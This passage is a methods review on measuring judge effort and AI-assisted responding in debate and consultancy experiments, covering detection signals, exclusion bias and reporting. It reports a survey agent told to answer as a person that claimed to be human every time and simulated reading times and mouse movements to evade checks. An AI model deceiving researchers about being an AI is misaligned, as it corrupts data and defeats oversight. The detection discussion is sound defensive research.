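Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey does not show that an agent can operate undetected on a recruitment platform. They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that runs its own platform account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Platforms such as Prolific track accounts and devices over time, so an agent would also need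 a believable history. They add that he withheld his code, which prevents others from testing the result. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but these ties do not invalidate the distinction.

### How common AI assistance is

The best available comparison of platforms is Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and looked for written answers that a chatbot had probably helped produce. The suspected rate was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

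People may use chatbots more often than those Prolific figures suggest. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported having used AI to answer open-ended questions. That figure would include anyone who had done so even once, so it is not a rate for any one study. It would also include people who only had AI polish a sentence, which matters much less in a debate study than asking it for the verdict.

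The Prolific figure is more relevant to debate research because Rahman, Liu, Carro and their colleagues all recruited there. If 8% of the people in Carro and colleagues' main debate arm had submitted Claude Sonnet 4's more accurate answers, the rest would have been right about 55.7% of the time instead of 57.6%. The error would be about two percentage points, compared with a measured improvement of 16.

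Xu and Malkin found no participants using browser agents, but these agents were not yet widely available when they collected their data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a newer study that concluded "not yet", though two of its authors work for Prolific and a third has advised it. An outside researcher who studies survey integrity called the analysis rigorous.

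In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes an international trade in survey work, including the sale of Mechanical Turk worker accounts. He found that many supposed bots were people abroad who spoke little or no English. In a debate study, a recall check or a written answer should catch them, unless they use a chatbot to translate or reply.

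### Signals that still detect AI use

Xu and Malkin recorded participants' keystrokes, tab switches, mouse activity and copied or pasted text. Copying and pasting was the most reliable sign of AI-generated answers. Suspected AI answers were also longer and more detailed, and the people who submitted them answered simple attention checks in distinctive ways.

Software that judges the text alone is less dependable. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared real answers to three surveys with answers generated by several AI models. Existing detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. These agents still left traces in their overall pattern of behavior, and combining several traces raised the average detection score by 0.14 over the best existing detector. The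 score is the probability that the method rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining traces makes sense because an agent can avoid any single trace if its instructions mention it.

Attention checks may still help detect AI agents. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models struggle with different aspects of the checks. Mixing formats should therefore catch more agents than repeating one format, at least until the models improve.

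Researchers can also ask directly whether a respondent is an AI. Xu and Malkin found that agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and declined to complete surveys meant for people. Westwood, however, instructed his agent to answer as a person. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was an AI model, it typed 17 every time. A direct question can catch someone who uses an ordinary agent without much thought, but not someone who has set one up to deceive.

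Asking participants not to use AI takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked, but use on that platform was already so low without the request that the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but was followed by worse answers, so recording copying and pasting seems safer than blocking it.

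Debate studies need to record copying as well as pasting. A survey participant who uses a chatbot usually has to paste its answer into a box, whereas a judge can copy the transcript into a chatbot, read its verdict and click a button. The only trace may be that the judge selected and copied the whole debate, and even that is missing if the judge photographs the screen or uses an assistant built into the browser. Copying alone doesn't prove chatbot use, since a judge may want the text in a notes file. The evidence is much stronger if the judge copies the entire transcript and, a minute later, pastes in a polished explanation without typing anything.

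## How well the indicators measure effort

A researcher who calls a judge disengaged because of a short reading time or a missed recall question assumes that the software recorded the behavior correctly, that the behavior varies with effort, that little else affects it, and that effort affects it equally in every protocol. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

### From a recorded behavior to effort

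Simple recording errors are the easiest to fix. When a judge changes tabs, for instance, the browser can log the action twice, once because the window lost focus and once because the page is hidden. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI and human tutoring for a graduate admissions test, excluded students who left a test page more than ten times and counted each such pair of entries as one departure. Without that rule, a student who left six times could have been recorded as leaving 12 times and excluded. A harder problem is that an accurate log may not come from a human judge. Westwood's survey agent simulated reading times and mouse movements, so its log could be accurate even though nobody had read anything.

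The indicators are weakest at measuring how much effort judges put into weighing the arguments, because reading depth and recall scores cannot identify a judge who reads everything and then picks at random. Some indicators also stop varying once they reach a limit. For example, Liu and colleagues' interface required every judge to open all six turns, so a count of turns opened would be six for everyone.

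Ability is the main alternative to effort as an explanation for short response times. In *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019) studied 401 German fifth and sixth graders who answered 36 science questions. The point at which students began to guess rapidly was related to their general cognitive ability and working memory. A judge who gives up because the text is too hard produces the same short time as one who doesn't try, but only the second is disengaged. Clear evidence can also shorten times, as it does in the drift-diffusion model.

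Effort probably doesn't affect an indicator equally in every protocol, because the protocols set different tasks. Northcutt and colleagues required students with an AI tutor to send at least three messages and attempt at least five practice answers, and excluded 186 sessions for too little participation. Students in the control group watched unrelated videos and had no tutor, so these minimums could not apply to them.

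An indicator can suggest a difference in effort where none exists if its false positive rate differs between debate and consultancy. Suppose that judges are disengaged for 10% of verdicts in both conditions, and that the indicator flags 60% of those verdicts in both. If it also flags 8% of engaged verdicts in debate but 16% in consultancy, it will flag 13.2% of all debate verdicts and 20.4% of all consultancy verdicts. A researcher who compared only these overall rates would wrongly conclude that consultancy judges tried less hard.

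### Agreement between indicators

The easiest way to test an indicator is to check whether it flags the same people as another indicator. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, asked participants which of two equally good ways of packing items into bins was easier to understand. In two of the 25 trials, the catch trials, the solutions were identical, and participants were supposed to press a button for duplicates. The researchers excluded anyone who missed both catch trials and anyone who pressed the button in at least two other trials.

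In the exploratory study, 14 of 114 participants failed both catch trials, 30 met the button-use criterion, and only 3 met both criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, about 3.7 participants would be expected to meet both (14 × 30 ÷ 114). The two criteria matched for 67% of participants, compared with 68% expected by chance. The later confirmatory study adds little evidence, because only one of its 87 participants failed both catch trials.

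The two criteria do not necessarily both measure noise, because they depend on opposite uses of the same button. Someone who never presses it fails both catch trials and cannot meet the button-use criterion, while someone who presses it constantly passes the catch trials. The button-use criterion may also have flagged some careful participants. Two of the other trials showed the same solution twice, with the items or bins in a different order. A participant who recognized the repeated solution and pressed the button in both trials would have met the criterion for exclusion.

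Low overlap can also mean that each indicator detects a different kind of carelessness. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, note that most detection methods for surveys find only specific types of careless answering. In a debate study, few verdicts will fail both a minimum reading time check, which catches judges who rush, and an idle time limit, which catches judges who leave the task.

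Comparing each judge's flags across debates helps to show whether a flag reflects a habit or is mostly noise. If it reflects a habit, judges who set it off in one debate will be more likely than others to set it off in the next. However, the habit may be fast reading or poor English instead of carelessness.

High agreement between indicators needs the same caution, since two debate indicators may agree only because both come from the same timer. In *More than just noise* (2026), a survey study, respondents who failed an instructed item also contradicted themselves more and gave longer runs of identical answers, with the longest run averaging 15.2 answers, compared with 9.3 for other respondents. These indicators all concern how people fill in rating scales, which debate judges rarely do.

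### Why accuracy is a poor yardstick

Another way to test the indicators is to check whether judges who seem engaged are right more often. This works fairly well in education. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports that students with less response-time effort tend to get lower scores. The test may work less well in debate and consultancy, where an engaged judge can still be persuaded by someone arguing for the wrong answer.

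Engaged judges also get hard debates wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right about the story of a missing briefcase, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If these judges were engaged, a perfect measure of effort would predict lower accuracy on that story, and a researcher who tested the measure against accuracy would reject it.

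The necklace story suggests that judges can read a debate and still choose the wrong answer. Thirteen judges reasoned mainly from who had the opportunity to steal the necklace, and only two of them were right. Many pointed to the innocent colonel's large pockets, a detail they could have learned only by reading the debate. Of the 34 who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, but nothing in the explanations suggests that the first group read less. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since judges who rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

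These results are consistent with persuasive falsehoods misleading careful readers more than careless ones, but they don't establish it. That would require many judges on each debate, with accuracy on some debates falling as reading time or recall rose. Even that pattern could arise because judges who already favor the wrong side spend longer on its arguments. Randomly assigning some judges a bonus for correct verdicts would distinguish between these explanations. If the bonus made judges read more and choose the wrong answer more often on the same debates, the extra care would be causing the additional errors. A separate group of judges should identify the misleading debates beforehand, since debates picked for low accuracy in the same data will include some where judges did badly by chance.

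### Experiments that change effort

Experiments give the best evidence because the researcher knows who had a reason to try harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Each student first worked on one type of problem without a bonus. The researchers then offered each student a bonus for another type, with a maximum of either $1.30 or $130, chosen at random. The larger sum was more than these students' typical monthly income.

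Response times rose by about 40% with the very high bonus. The error rate did not detectably change in five of the six tasks, and between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong. Within each pay level, the correlation between time and performance was very small. Because the bonus raised response times but hardly changed accuracy, these results support using time as a measure of effort and count against using accuracy to validate that measure. However, some of the extra time could have been anxious hesitation.

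Response times in the same experiment were almost identical with no bonus and with the standard one. Liu and colleagues offered 50 cents for a correct verdict, after budget limits made them halve the planned bonus. A sum that small may not have changed how anyone read.

Instructions can produce larger differences. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments. In the first, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully, to answer the last third carelessly, or to answer everything carelessly. They told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught.

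The table shows how well each measure separated careless from careful participants. A score of 0.5 means the measure did no better than chance, and 1 means it rated every careless participant as more suspicious than every careful one. The bogus items were statements such as "I have never used a computer".

| Measure | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 0.87 | 0.68 |
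| Three bogus items | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All effective indirect measures combined | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The column for partial carelessness is more relevant to debate studies, because many disengaged judges will probably read the opening and skim the rest. Time is a much weaker indicator of this kind of carelessness. The combined measure does well, but Goldammer and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same participants, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Most of its components also rely on patterns across dozens of ratings, but a debate judge may give only one verdict.

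In the fourth experiment, Prolific participants answered the questionnaire carefully and later repeated it, some of them carelessly. Time scored 0.91 for full carelessness and 0.69 for partial. Practice may explain some of this, since people answer the same questions faster the second time. Eight bogus items scored 0.98 and 0.89, well above the three used in the first experiment, so the number and choice of items matter a lot.

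People who follow an instruction to be careless may behave differently from people who are bored. Researchers can still use instructed carelessness to test whether an indicator responds to a known lapse, but not to estimate how common such lapses are.

Time pressure is less suitable for testing whether an indicator measures effort. A 60-second deadline on an 800-word debate guarantees that judges will skip text, so it can test whether a reading-depth score detects skipping. But those judges skip text because of the deadline rather than unwillingness to read, and they may concentrate harder than usual.

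Forcing people to wait does not seem to create effort. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* (Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) examined a German vocational test that blocked the "next" button for two seconds after each question appeared. The block interrupted rapid responses but hardly changed behavior. The software also logged clicks on the blocked button, which helped distinguish people who had probably clicked by accident and then worked on the question from those who kept clicking and had probably not tried. Debate interfaces with a countdown could log early clicks in the same way.

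### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good flag will often be wrong when most judges are engaged. Suppose that 40 of 400 judgments are disengaged, and that a flag marks 60% of those and 8% of the rest. It marks 24 disengaged judgments and about 29 engaged ones, so only 45% of the 53 it marks are disengaged.

Requiring two flags improves this if the flags are independent among engaged judgments and among disengaged ones. If they are, and the second flag has the same rates as the first, then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of disengaged judgments and 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of engaged ones set off both flags.

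| Rule | Disengaged judgments marked (of 40) | Engaged judgments marked (of 360) | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 24.0 | 28.8 | 45% |
| Either of two independent flags | 33.6 | 55.3 | 38% |
| Both of two independent flags | 14.4 | 2.3 | 86% |
| Both flags, if half the engaged judgments that set off one also set off the other | 14.4 | 14.4 | 50% |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the two signals having independent errors. A fast but careful reader is likely to trip both a speed cap and a reading-depth threshold, so requiring both does little to prevent false flags. A speed cap works better with a recall question about the last turn, which fast, careful readers should still be able to answer. Even when the errors are independent, requiring two signals misses almost two-thirds of the disengaged judgments.

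The result depends just as much on how common disengagement is. With the single flag, if only 8 of the 400 judgments were disengaged, 13% of the marks would be right. If 120 were, the figure would be 76%. Researchers who know a flag's two error rates can estimate the share of disengaged judgments without knowing which they are:

share disengaged = (share marked − 0.08) ÷ (0.60 − 0.08).

For the 53 marks above, this gives back 10%. But the rates have to come from judges and transcripts like those in the study. In the conscript experiment, a threshold on the three bogus items caught 47% of the fully careless participants and wrongly marked 5% of the careful ones. At those rates, if 40 of 400 judgments were disengaged, about half of the marks would be right.

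### A threshold for each judge

Using the same reading-speed threshold for every judge lets slow readers skip more than fast ones. Under the cap of 400 words per minute, a judge who normally reads at 180 can skip up to 55% of a debate, but one who reads at 350 can skip only 12.5%.

A personal threshold is set relative to each judge's usual reading pace. If it flags judges at one and a half times that pace, the limit is 270 words per minute for the slow reader and 525 for the fast one, and both reach it by skipping a third of the text.

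The difficulty is measuring a judge's usual reading pace. Suppose that the logarithm of a careful judge's reading rate varies from one text to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2. If researchers knew the usual pace exactly, the flag would wrongly mark about 2% of that judge's verdicts. If they estimated the pace from a single passage, error in the estimate would raise the share wrongly marked to about 8%. With ten passages, the share would be just under 3%.

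Khan and colleagues' judges gave enough verdicts for a good estimate of their usual reading speed, but judges who see only one debate need a separate reading test. The practice round in Liu and colleagues' study would be a poor substitute. Its 16 seconds of countdowns imply only about 160 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an average pace. Judges were also still learning the controls, so many would read more slowly than usual and then seem suspiciously fast in the main debate.

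A personal threshold also misses judges who always skim, because skimming is their usual pace. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each judge's baseline on a passage followed by recall questions and by setting a lenient maximum reading speed for all judges. When judges give many verdicts, a baseline from their early verdicts works well for detecting those who tire later.

### Second-language readers, older judges and judges with disabilities

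An indicator's average error rate can be acceptable even when its error rate for a small group is high. Suppose that 50 of the 360 engaged judgments come from people reading in a second language. If a recall check wrongly marks 20% of those judgments and 6% of the others as disengaged, the overall error rate is still about 8%.

A speed cap rarely marks slow readers as disengaged by mistake, but upper time limits, recall questions and required explanations are more likely to. A judge with dyslexia may need to reread, one with a motor impairment may take longer to click, and one with an attention disorder may leave the page often and still read everything. As with screen readers, researchers can invite participants to mention such needs before the study and drop the affected indicators for those who do.

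A higher rate of flags in one group can reflect a real difference in effort. Persic-Beck and colleagues cite research that found less effort among people who took a test in a language other than their own, and among older people in one of the two subjects covered. Adjusting thresholds until every group is flagged at the same rate could therefore hide real disengagement. It is better to take judges who have shown by other means that they read the text, and compare how often they are flagged in each group. This comparison needs enough people in each group. Liu and colleagues' 400 participants were 18 to 73 years old, but only six were 65 or over.

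Wrongly rejecting a participant's submission could also exclude them from similar studies. Liu and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with a 100% approval rate on Prolific. Researchers should pay for flagged work unless the evidence of bad faith is strong.

### What happens when judges learn the rule

Judges who know that researchers score reading time can leave the page open without reading. Persic-Beck and colleagues raised the same concern about the blocked button, because participants might learn to wait two seconds and then guess, which would remove the trace of disengagement without adding any effort.

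Participants who try to hide carelessness may still be detected. Response time separated the participants assigned to answer carelessly well from those assigned to answer carefully, even though the careless group was trying not to get caught. But that group had also been told to hurry and had not been told what the researchers would measure. People who take many online studies can work out common detection rules or hear about them from others.

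Researchers should tell participants what the software records, but they need not publish the thresholds until data collection ends. They can preregister the rules under an embargo. Recall questions about a randomly chosen turn are harder to game than a timer, because the easiest way for a person working alone to prepare for them is to read the debate.

### A validation study for debate

A study of 200 judges, half in debate and half in consultancy, could test most of this at moderate cost. Before assigning anyone to a protocol, the researchers would measure each judge's reading pace on several short passages and ask about first language, age and any needs that affect reading. Each judge would then read ten finished transcripts of similar length.

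| Transcripts per judge | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ordinary transcript, 20 cents for a correct verdict | Usual behavior |
| 1 | Ordinary transcript, $20 for a correct verdict | Effect of a strong reason to try |
| 2 | Planted trial with a plain right answer | Whether judges read to the decisive argument |
| 1 | Instruction to read only the opening turns | Share of known skimming that each flag catches |

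The software would randomly choose which ordinary transcript carries the large bonus and show the judge the amount before they start reading. The instruction to skim would come last so that it does not affect the other verdicts. The large bonuses would cost at most $4,000.

The software would log how long each turn of every transcript was visible, along with scrolling, early clicks, page departures, copying, and any request to see the text around a quotation. After the verdict, judges would answer recall questions about the last turns. Northcutt and colleagues did not exclude anyone merely because timing data were insufficient, and none of their exclusion rules used the final test score. Both practices are worth copying. However, they assigned each excluded session one main reason, which conceals overlap between reasons. The debate study should report every combination of flags, as Pegler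 and colleagues did for their two criteria.

The large bonus tests whether an indicator varies with effort. If recall improves but reading time stays the same, reading time is a poor measure of effort. If neither changes, the bonus was probably too small. Comparing the bonus's effect in debate and consultancy tests whether effort changes the indicator equally in both. If the logarithm of a judge's reading time varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% increase in one protocol and an 18% increase in the other.

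The 200 skimmed transcripts would show what share of this kind of disengagement each flag catches, to within about seven percentage points. False alarms are harder to count, because nobody can be certain that a judge was engaged. The best approximation of engaged judging is the set of verdicts made with the large bonus by judges who also answered the recall questions correctly. Researchers should set the thresholds using half the judges and calculate the error rates from the other half.

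With finished transcripts, every judge of a case reads the same text, but judges can't question the debaters. Including such questions would require a separate study with live sessions. A $20 bonus also gives judges a good reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. Some judges should therefore work on supervised computers without internet access, so researchers can check whether the bonus has the same effect there.

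## Excluding judgments without biasing the comparison

Whether to drop a flagged judgment depends on the study's estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. Careless verdicts are noise if the study estimates how often judges are right under a protocol when they read and weigh the arguments, but they are part of the data if it estimates how often all judges are right, including careless ones.

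### Attentive judges or judges as they come

The case for studying attentive judges is that the theory behind debate concerns judges who follow the arguments. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, only a judge who reads the refutation can benefit. A developer that relied on debate could also train its judges, pay them well and check their work, so strangers recruited for 15 minutes may not show how those judges would perform.

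One reason to keep disengaged judges in the analysis is that the protocol itself may have bored or confused them. If consultancy tires judges and some of them stop reading, excluding those judges hides a drawback of consultancy. Careless verdicts would also affect the reward if a developer used verdicts to train a model.

The two estimands can rank protocols differently. Suppose attentive judges are right 84% of the time under one protocol and 80% under another, but 20% of verdicts are guesses under the first and 5% under the second. Accuracy across all verdicts is then 77.2% under the first protocol and 78.5% under the second. The first is better if a developer can keep judges attentive, and the second is better otherwise.

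Researchers who want to measure accuracy across all judges, including disengaged ones, should keep every verdict and use the flags only to describe how the judges behaved. But if a developer plans to discard flagged verdicts and send the same debates to new judges, the filter is part of the protocol, and the study should do the same and report the extra judging required. If the study discards verdicts without replacing them, the remaining ones may come mostly from the easier debates.

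Researchers who want accuracy with attentive judges can't avoid leaving some people out. The difficulty is doing so without changing the comparison.

### How exclusion undoes randomization

Random assignment makes the debate and consultancy groups alike, on average, in skill, knowledge and patience, so a later difference in accuracy is due to the protocol or to chance. But reading time and recall scores are post-treatment variables: researchers measure them after assignment, and the protocol may have affected them. If researchers drop judges because of such a variable, the two groups may no longer be alike.

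In the invented study below, the protocol doesn't affect any judge's accuracy. Each group has 100 skilled judges and 100 less skilled ones. The recall check is harder to pass in consultancy, and only less skilled judges fail it.

| Judges | Accuracy under either protocol | Assigned to each protocol | Kept in debate | Kept in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Less skilled | 50% | 100 | 90 | 50 |
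| All | 65% | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| Accuracy of those kept | | | 65.8% | 70.0% |

With all judges included, accuracy is 65% in both groups. After exclusion, consultancy appears 4.2 points better, because two-thirds of its remaining judges are skilled, compared with just over half in debate.

Exclusions can bias the comparison even when both conditions have the same exclusion rate. If a speed rule removed 25 skilled fast readers from debate and a recall check removed 25 less skilled judges from consultancy, each group would keep 175 judges, but accuracy would be 62.9% in debate and 67.1% in consultancy.

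Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*, found that leading political science journals often published experiments with this flaw. They showed that it also arises when researchers keep everyone but adjust for a post-treatment variable in a regression, or analyze a subgroup defined by one. A debate study therefore can't avoid it by controlling for reading time. Manipulation checks, like recall checks, test whether participants took in what the experiment showed them. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found that dropping people who fail can cause serious bias, and advised researchers to focus on results that include everyone.

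The size of the bias depends on how many people researchers drop and how different those people are from the ones they keep. Excluding 3% of judgments can change a protocol's accuracy by at most three percentage points, but excluding a quarter can change it by much more.

In the tutoring experiment by Northcutt and colleagues, a questionable minimum for participation removed 186 sessions from the group with AI tutors, about 8% of the AI sessions that had passed every other check. Students who barely used the tutor probably learned less from it, so dropping them should make AI tutoring look better. If those students had gained no more than the control group, including them would have lowered the average gain from AI tutoring by about half a percentage point, and AI tutoring would have trailed human tutoring by about 1.1 points instead of 0.6. That is still well within the 4.09 points that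 the study allowed for calling the two equivalent, so its conclusion would probably have been the same without the filter.

### Choosing engaged judges for one protocol

Researchers can create the same imbalance by selecting judges between the phases of a study. Rahman and colleagues ran all their consultancy sessions first, with 68 judges, and then invited 51 of those judges to the debate phase, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully. The main comparison is between 448 consultancy sessions from the full group and 448 debate sessions from the selected group.

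The 51 engaged judges are three-quarters of the 68. Suppose they are right 65% of the time under either protocol and the other 17 are right 50% of the time. The full group would then be right 61.25% of the time, so using only the engaged judges would add 3.75 points to debate's accuracy. The reported advantage of debate was about ten points.

A closer estimate starts from the published figure that judges were right in 60.0% of consultancies. If the 17 judges left out of the debate phase gave a quarter of those verdicts and were right half the time, the other 51 must have been right 63.3% of the time. Those 51 judges were right in 70.1% of debates, so debate would lead by 6.8 points. That lead is about two standard errors, and it would be even less certain after accounting for each judge giving several verdicts.

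Excluding the 17 judges is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. It would do so only if they had been right about 30% of the time, far worse than guessing. If they had disengaged by repeating their first answers, they would have been right about 61% of the time, and excluding them would have made almost no difference.

Rahman and colleagues do not report a comparison limited to the 51 judges who took part in both phases. Their regressions include a random effect for each judge, which allows some judges to be more accurate than others. But the method assumes that these differences are unrelated to the protocol, and choosing the more engaged judges for debate violates that assumption, so the random effects can only partly correct for the selection.

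Before reading the arguments, judges answered correctly 63.2% of the time in the debate phase and 61.4% in the consultancy phase, so the selected judges did not know much more about COVID-19. This is only partly reassuring, because the selected judges may have read the arguments more carefully, which first answers don't measure.

The study's data are public, so other researchers could recalculate consultancy accuracy for the 51 judges alone if the files link sessions to judges. That comparison would probably be slightly biased against debate, because the team picked these judges partly for how well they had reasoned in consultancy, and people picked for a good performance tend to do less well the next time. A cleaner design would choose the judges using a short trial before either phase.

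Practice is a separate problem. Every debate judge had already gone through the consultancy phase, in which judges completed an average of 6.6 sessions. They had learned the interface, become used to asking for evidence, and seen how GPT-4o argues, since it served as both adviser and debater. If practice added two points to debate accuracy and selection added 3.75, together they would account for more than half of the reported advantage. The earlier sessions may also have lowered debate accuracy, because judges who had spent over an hour on consultancies may have been tired of the task. First answers barely improved between the phases, which suggests that judges learned little about COVID-19 itself, but first answers do not show whether judges had become better at weighing arguments.

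Limiting the analysis to the same 51 judges would not remove the effect of practice. The team would have had to randomly assign half the judges to start with debate and half with consultancy, so that practice helped both protocols about equally.

### A reading-speed cap added to the plan

Liu and colleagues preregistered that they would exclude participants who failed a comprehension check or an attention check, but did not describe either check. They list their cap of 400 words per minute as a change to the plan, but do not make clear whether they chose it before or after seeing the verdicts. The timing matters because a researcher who chooses between caps of 300, 350 and 400 after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the best result, even without meaning to.

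The team applied its exclusions in all its analyses, so the paper has no result without the cap, but the published counts are enough to put limits on what that result would be. The team planned for 160 judges to read debates with a rhetorical trick on side A, 160 to read debates with one on side B, and 80 to read unaltered debates. After the exclusions, 148, 149 and 72 judges remained in those groups. Side A won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used the trick and 49.7% when side B did. The headline result, 8.6 points, is half the difference.

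If each group was assigned as many judges as planned, the exclusions removed 12 judges from one of these groups and 11 from the other. The table shows the result with those 23 judges included, under different assumptions about how they voted. The 23 include the two judges who failed the story check as well as those above the cap, because the paper does not give their conditions separately.

| Assumption about the 23 excluded judges | Shift toward the side using the trick |
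|---|---|
| All voted against that side | 4.4 points |
| Half voted for each side | 8.0 points |
| Voted like the judges who stayed in | 8.6 points |
| All voted for that side | 11.6 points |

The shift is positive in every row. A shift of 4.4 points would not be statistically significant, since the standard error is about 2.8 points, but there is no obvious reason why every fast reader would vote against the side using the trick. Random guessing is more plausible, and it changes the result by less than a point. The cap should have been preregistered, but it probably did not produce the finding. If the responses that Liu and colleagues released include the excluded judges, anyone can replace these limits with an exact figure.

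The design also limits bias because the two groups read debates with the same four kinds of trick and differed only in which side used them, so neither had much reason to skim more than the other. Comparisons between kinds of trick are more open to bias. Eight of 80 judges were excluded for the longer debates, in which one side gave an extra reason, and four for the debates with logical fallacies. Chance could easily explain that difference, but longer text may also encourage skimming.

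More people left the study than the exclusions removed. Besides the 400 completed submissions, 46 people returned theirs unfinished and two ran out of time. People who left before being assigned a debate would not bias the comparison, but those who quit partway through one could. The paper does not give separate counts for these two groups.

### What a retention figure includes

Carro and colleagues kept 507 of about 690 recruits, or 73%. The other 27% is not a measure of disengagement, because it includes people removed at random as well as those excluded by the attention check and speed rule. The team wanted about half the judges in each arm to start with the correct general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. Where one belief was too common, a script deleted some of the people who held it.

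Balancing the groups can by itself remove many participants. If 55% of the 690 recruits had held the more common belief, the script would have deleted 69 people. At 60%, it would have deleted 138, about three-quarters of everyone lost. The team describes the original split as reasonably balanced, which suggests a smaller number. Scheduling may also account for some of the losses, because one arm required several people to be in a chat room at the same time.

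Removing participants at random does not bias the comparison the way dropping careless judges can. Participants stated their general belief before they saw any argument, so the protocol could not have changed it, and within each belief group the script chose whom to remove at random. The removal does shrink the sample, and the remaining mix of beliefs may differ from the mix among the people recruited.

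The attention check is more of a concern, because participants answered it after the debate or consultancy. It doesn't invalidate the finding that accuracy rose in the main debate arm, which compares the same judges before and after, but it does limit that finding to judges who passed. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more vulnerable to bias. The reported percentages imply that 92 judges remained in the main debate arm and 80 in consultancy, but readers cannot tell which arm lost more without the number originally assigned to each.

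Comparing the remaining judges on something recorded before the arguments can help detect bias from exclusions. In this study, judges' first answers were right 41.3% of the time in the debate arm and 51.25% in the consultancy arm. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is weak evidence that the groups differed. It still affects the comparison, because judges who start with more wrong answers have more to correct.

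### Reducing the need for exclusion

The safest time to screen judges is before assigning them to a protocol. Liu and colleagues assigned debates to participants in the order they passed a comprehension check, so the debate could not have influenced who failed. A reading test would screen for effort more directly. Each recruit would read a passage about as long as a transcript and answer recall questions about its ending, and only those who passed would be randomly assigned to a protocol. The results would then describe people who can and will read such a text, which is close to the first estimand. Screening cannot catch a judge who reads the test passage carefully but skims the debate, so some flags will remain.

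Researchers should fix the rules for those flags in advance, in enough detail that someone else could apply them to the raw data and remove the same judges. They should specify the exact threshold, the timer it applies to, and what happens to a judge who fails one check and passes another, rather than just promise to exclude "inattentive participants." They should also state the estimand, because it determines whether the main analysis excludes anyone.

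An exclusion rule should not depend on whether the verdict was correct, even indirectly. Filtering on ratings of judges' explanations introduces this dependence if the raters know the right answer, and filtering on confidence can too. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. They reasonably presented this as a way to identify reliable verdicts, but it would be a misleading way to remove disengaged judges, because a careful judge may be unsure for good reason.

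An exclusion rule can bias the comparison even if it doesn't depend on the verdict. The recall check in the invented study did not use the verdict, but it still created a difference of 4.2 points.

### What to report for each protocol

Readers can judge the effect of exclusions only if they know how many there were under each protocol. Even careful papers omit these counts. Northcutt and colleagues list 1,441 excluded records by reason and by test section. The list is useful because it shows that 612 of those records had starting scores outside the permitted range, which the tutoring could not have affected. But it does not show how many exclusions came from the AI tutoring, human tutoring and control groups.

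A debate study should give the following for each protocol:

- the number of judges assigned, and the number who left without giving a verdict
- the number flagged by each rule, including overlaps between rules
- the number removed for other reasons, such as balancing beliefs
- first-answer accuracy for the judges who remain and for those removed
- final accuracy with everyone included, under the preregistered rule, and under a stricter and a looser version of it.

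If the difference between debate and consultancy is similar under every exclusion rule, readers don't need to decide which rule is best. If the difference appears under only one rule, researchers should report it as uncertain, even if that rule was preregistered. When judges give several verdicts each, researchers should also state whether a flag removes one verdict or all of that judge's verdicts.

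A statistical test can show whether the protocols lost different shares of judges. With 100 judges in each group, losing eight from one and 20 from the other would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.015). But a small study can easily miss a real difference in exclusions, so exclusions may bias the comparison even when the test result is not significant.

### Lee bounds

When the protocols lose different shares of judges, researchers can still calculate a range for the effect on attentive judges. The economist David Lee set out the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009). He was studying job training, which may change who finds work, but researchers observe wages only for people who have a job. In a debate study, passing the check corresponds to having a job, and accuracy to wages.

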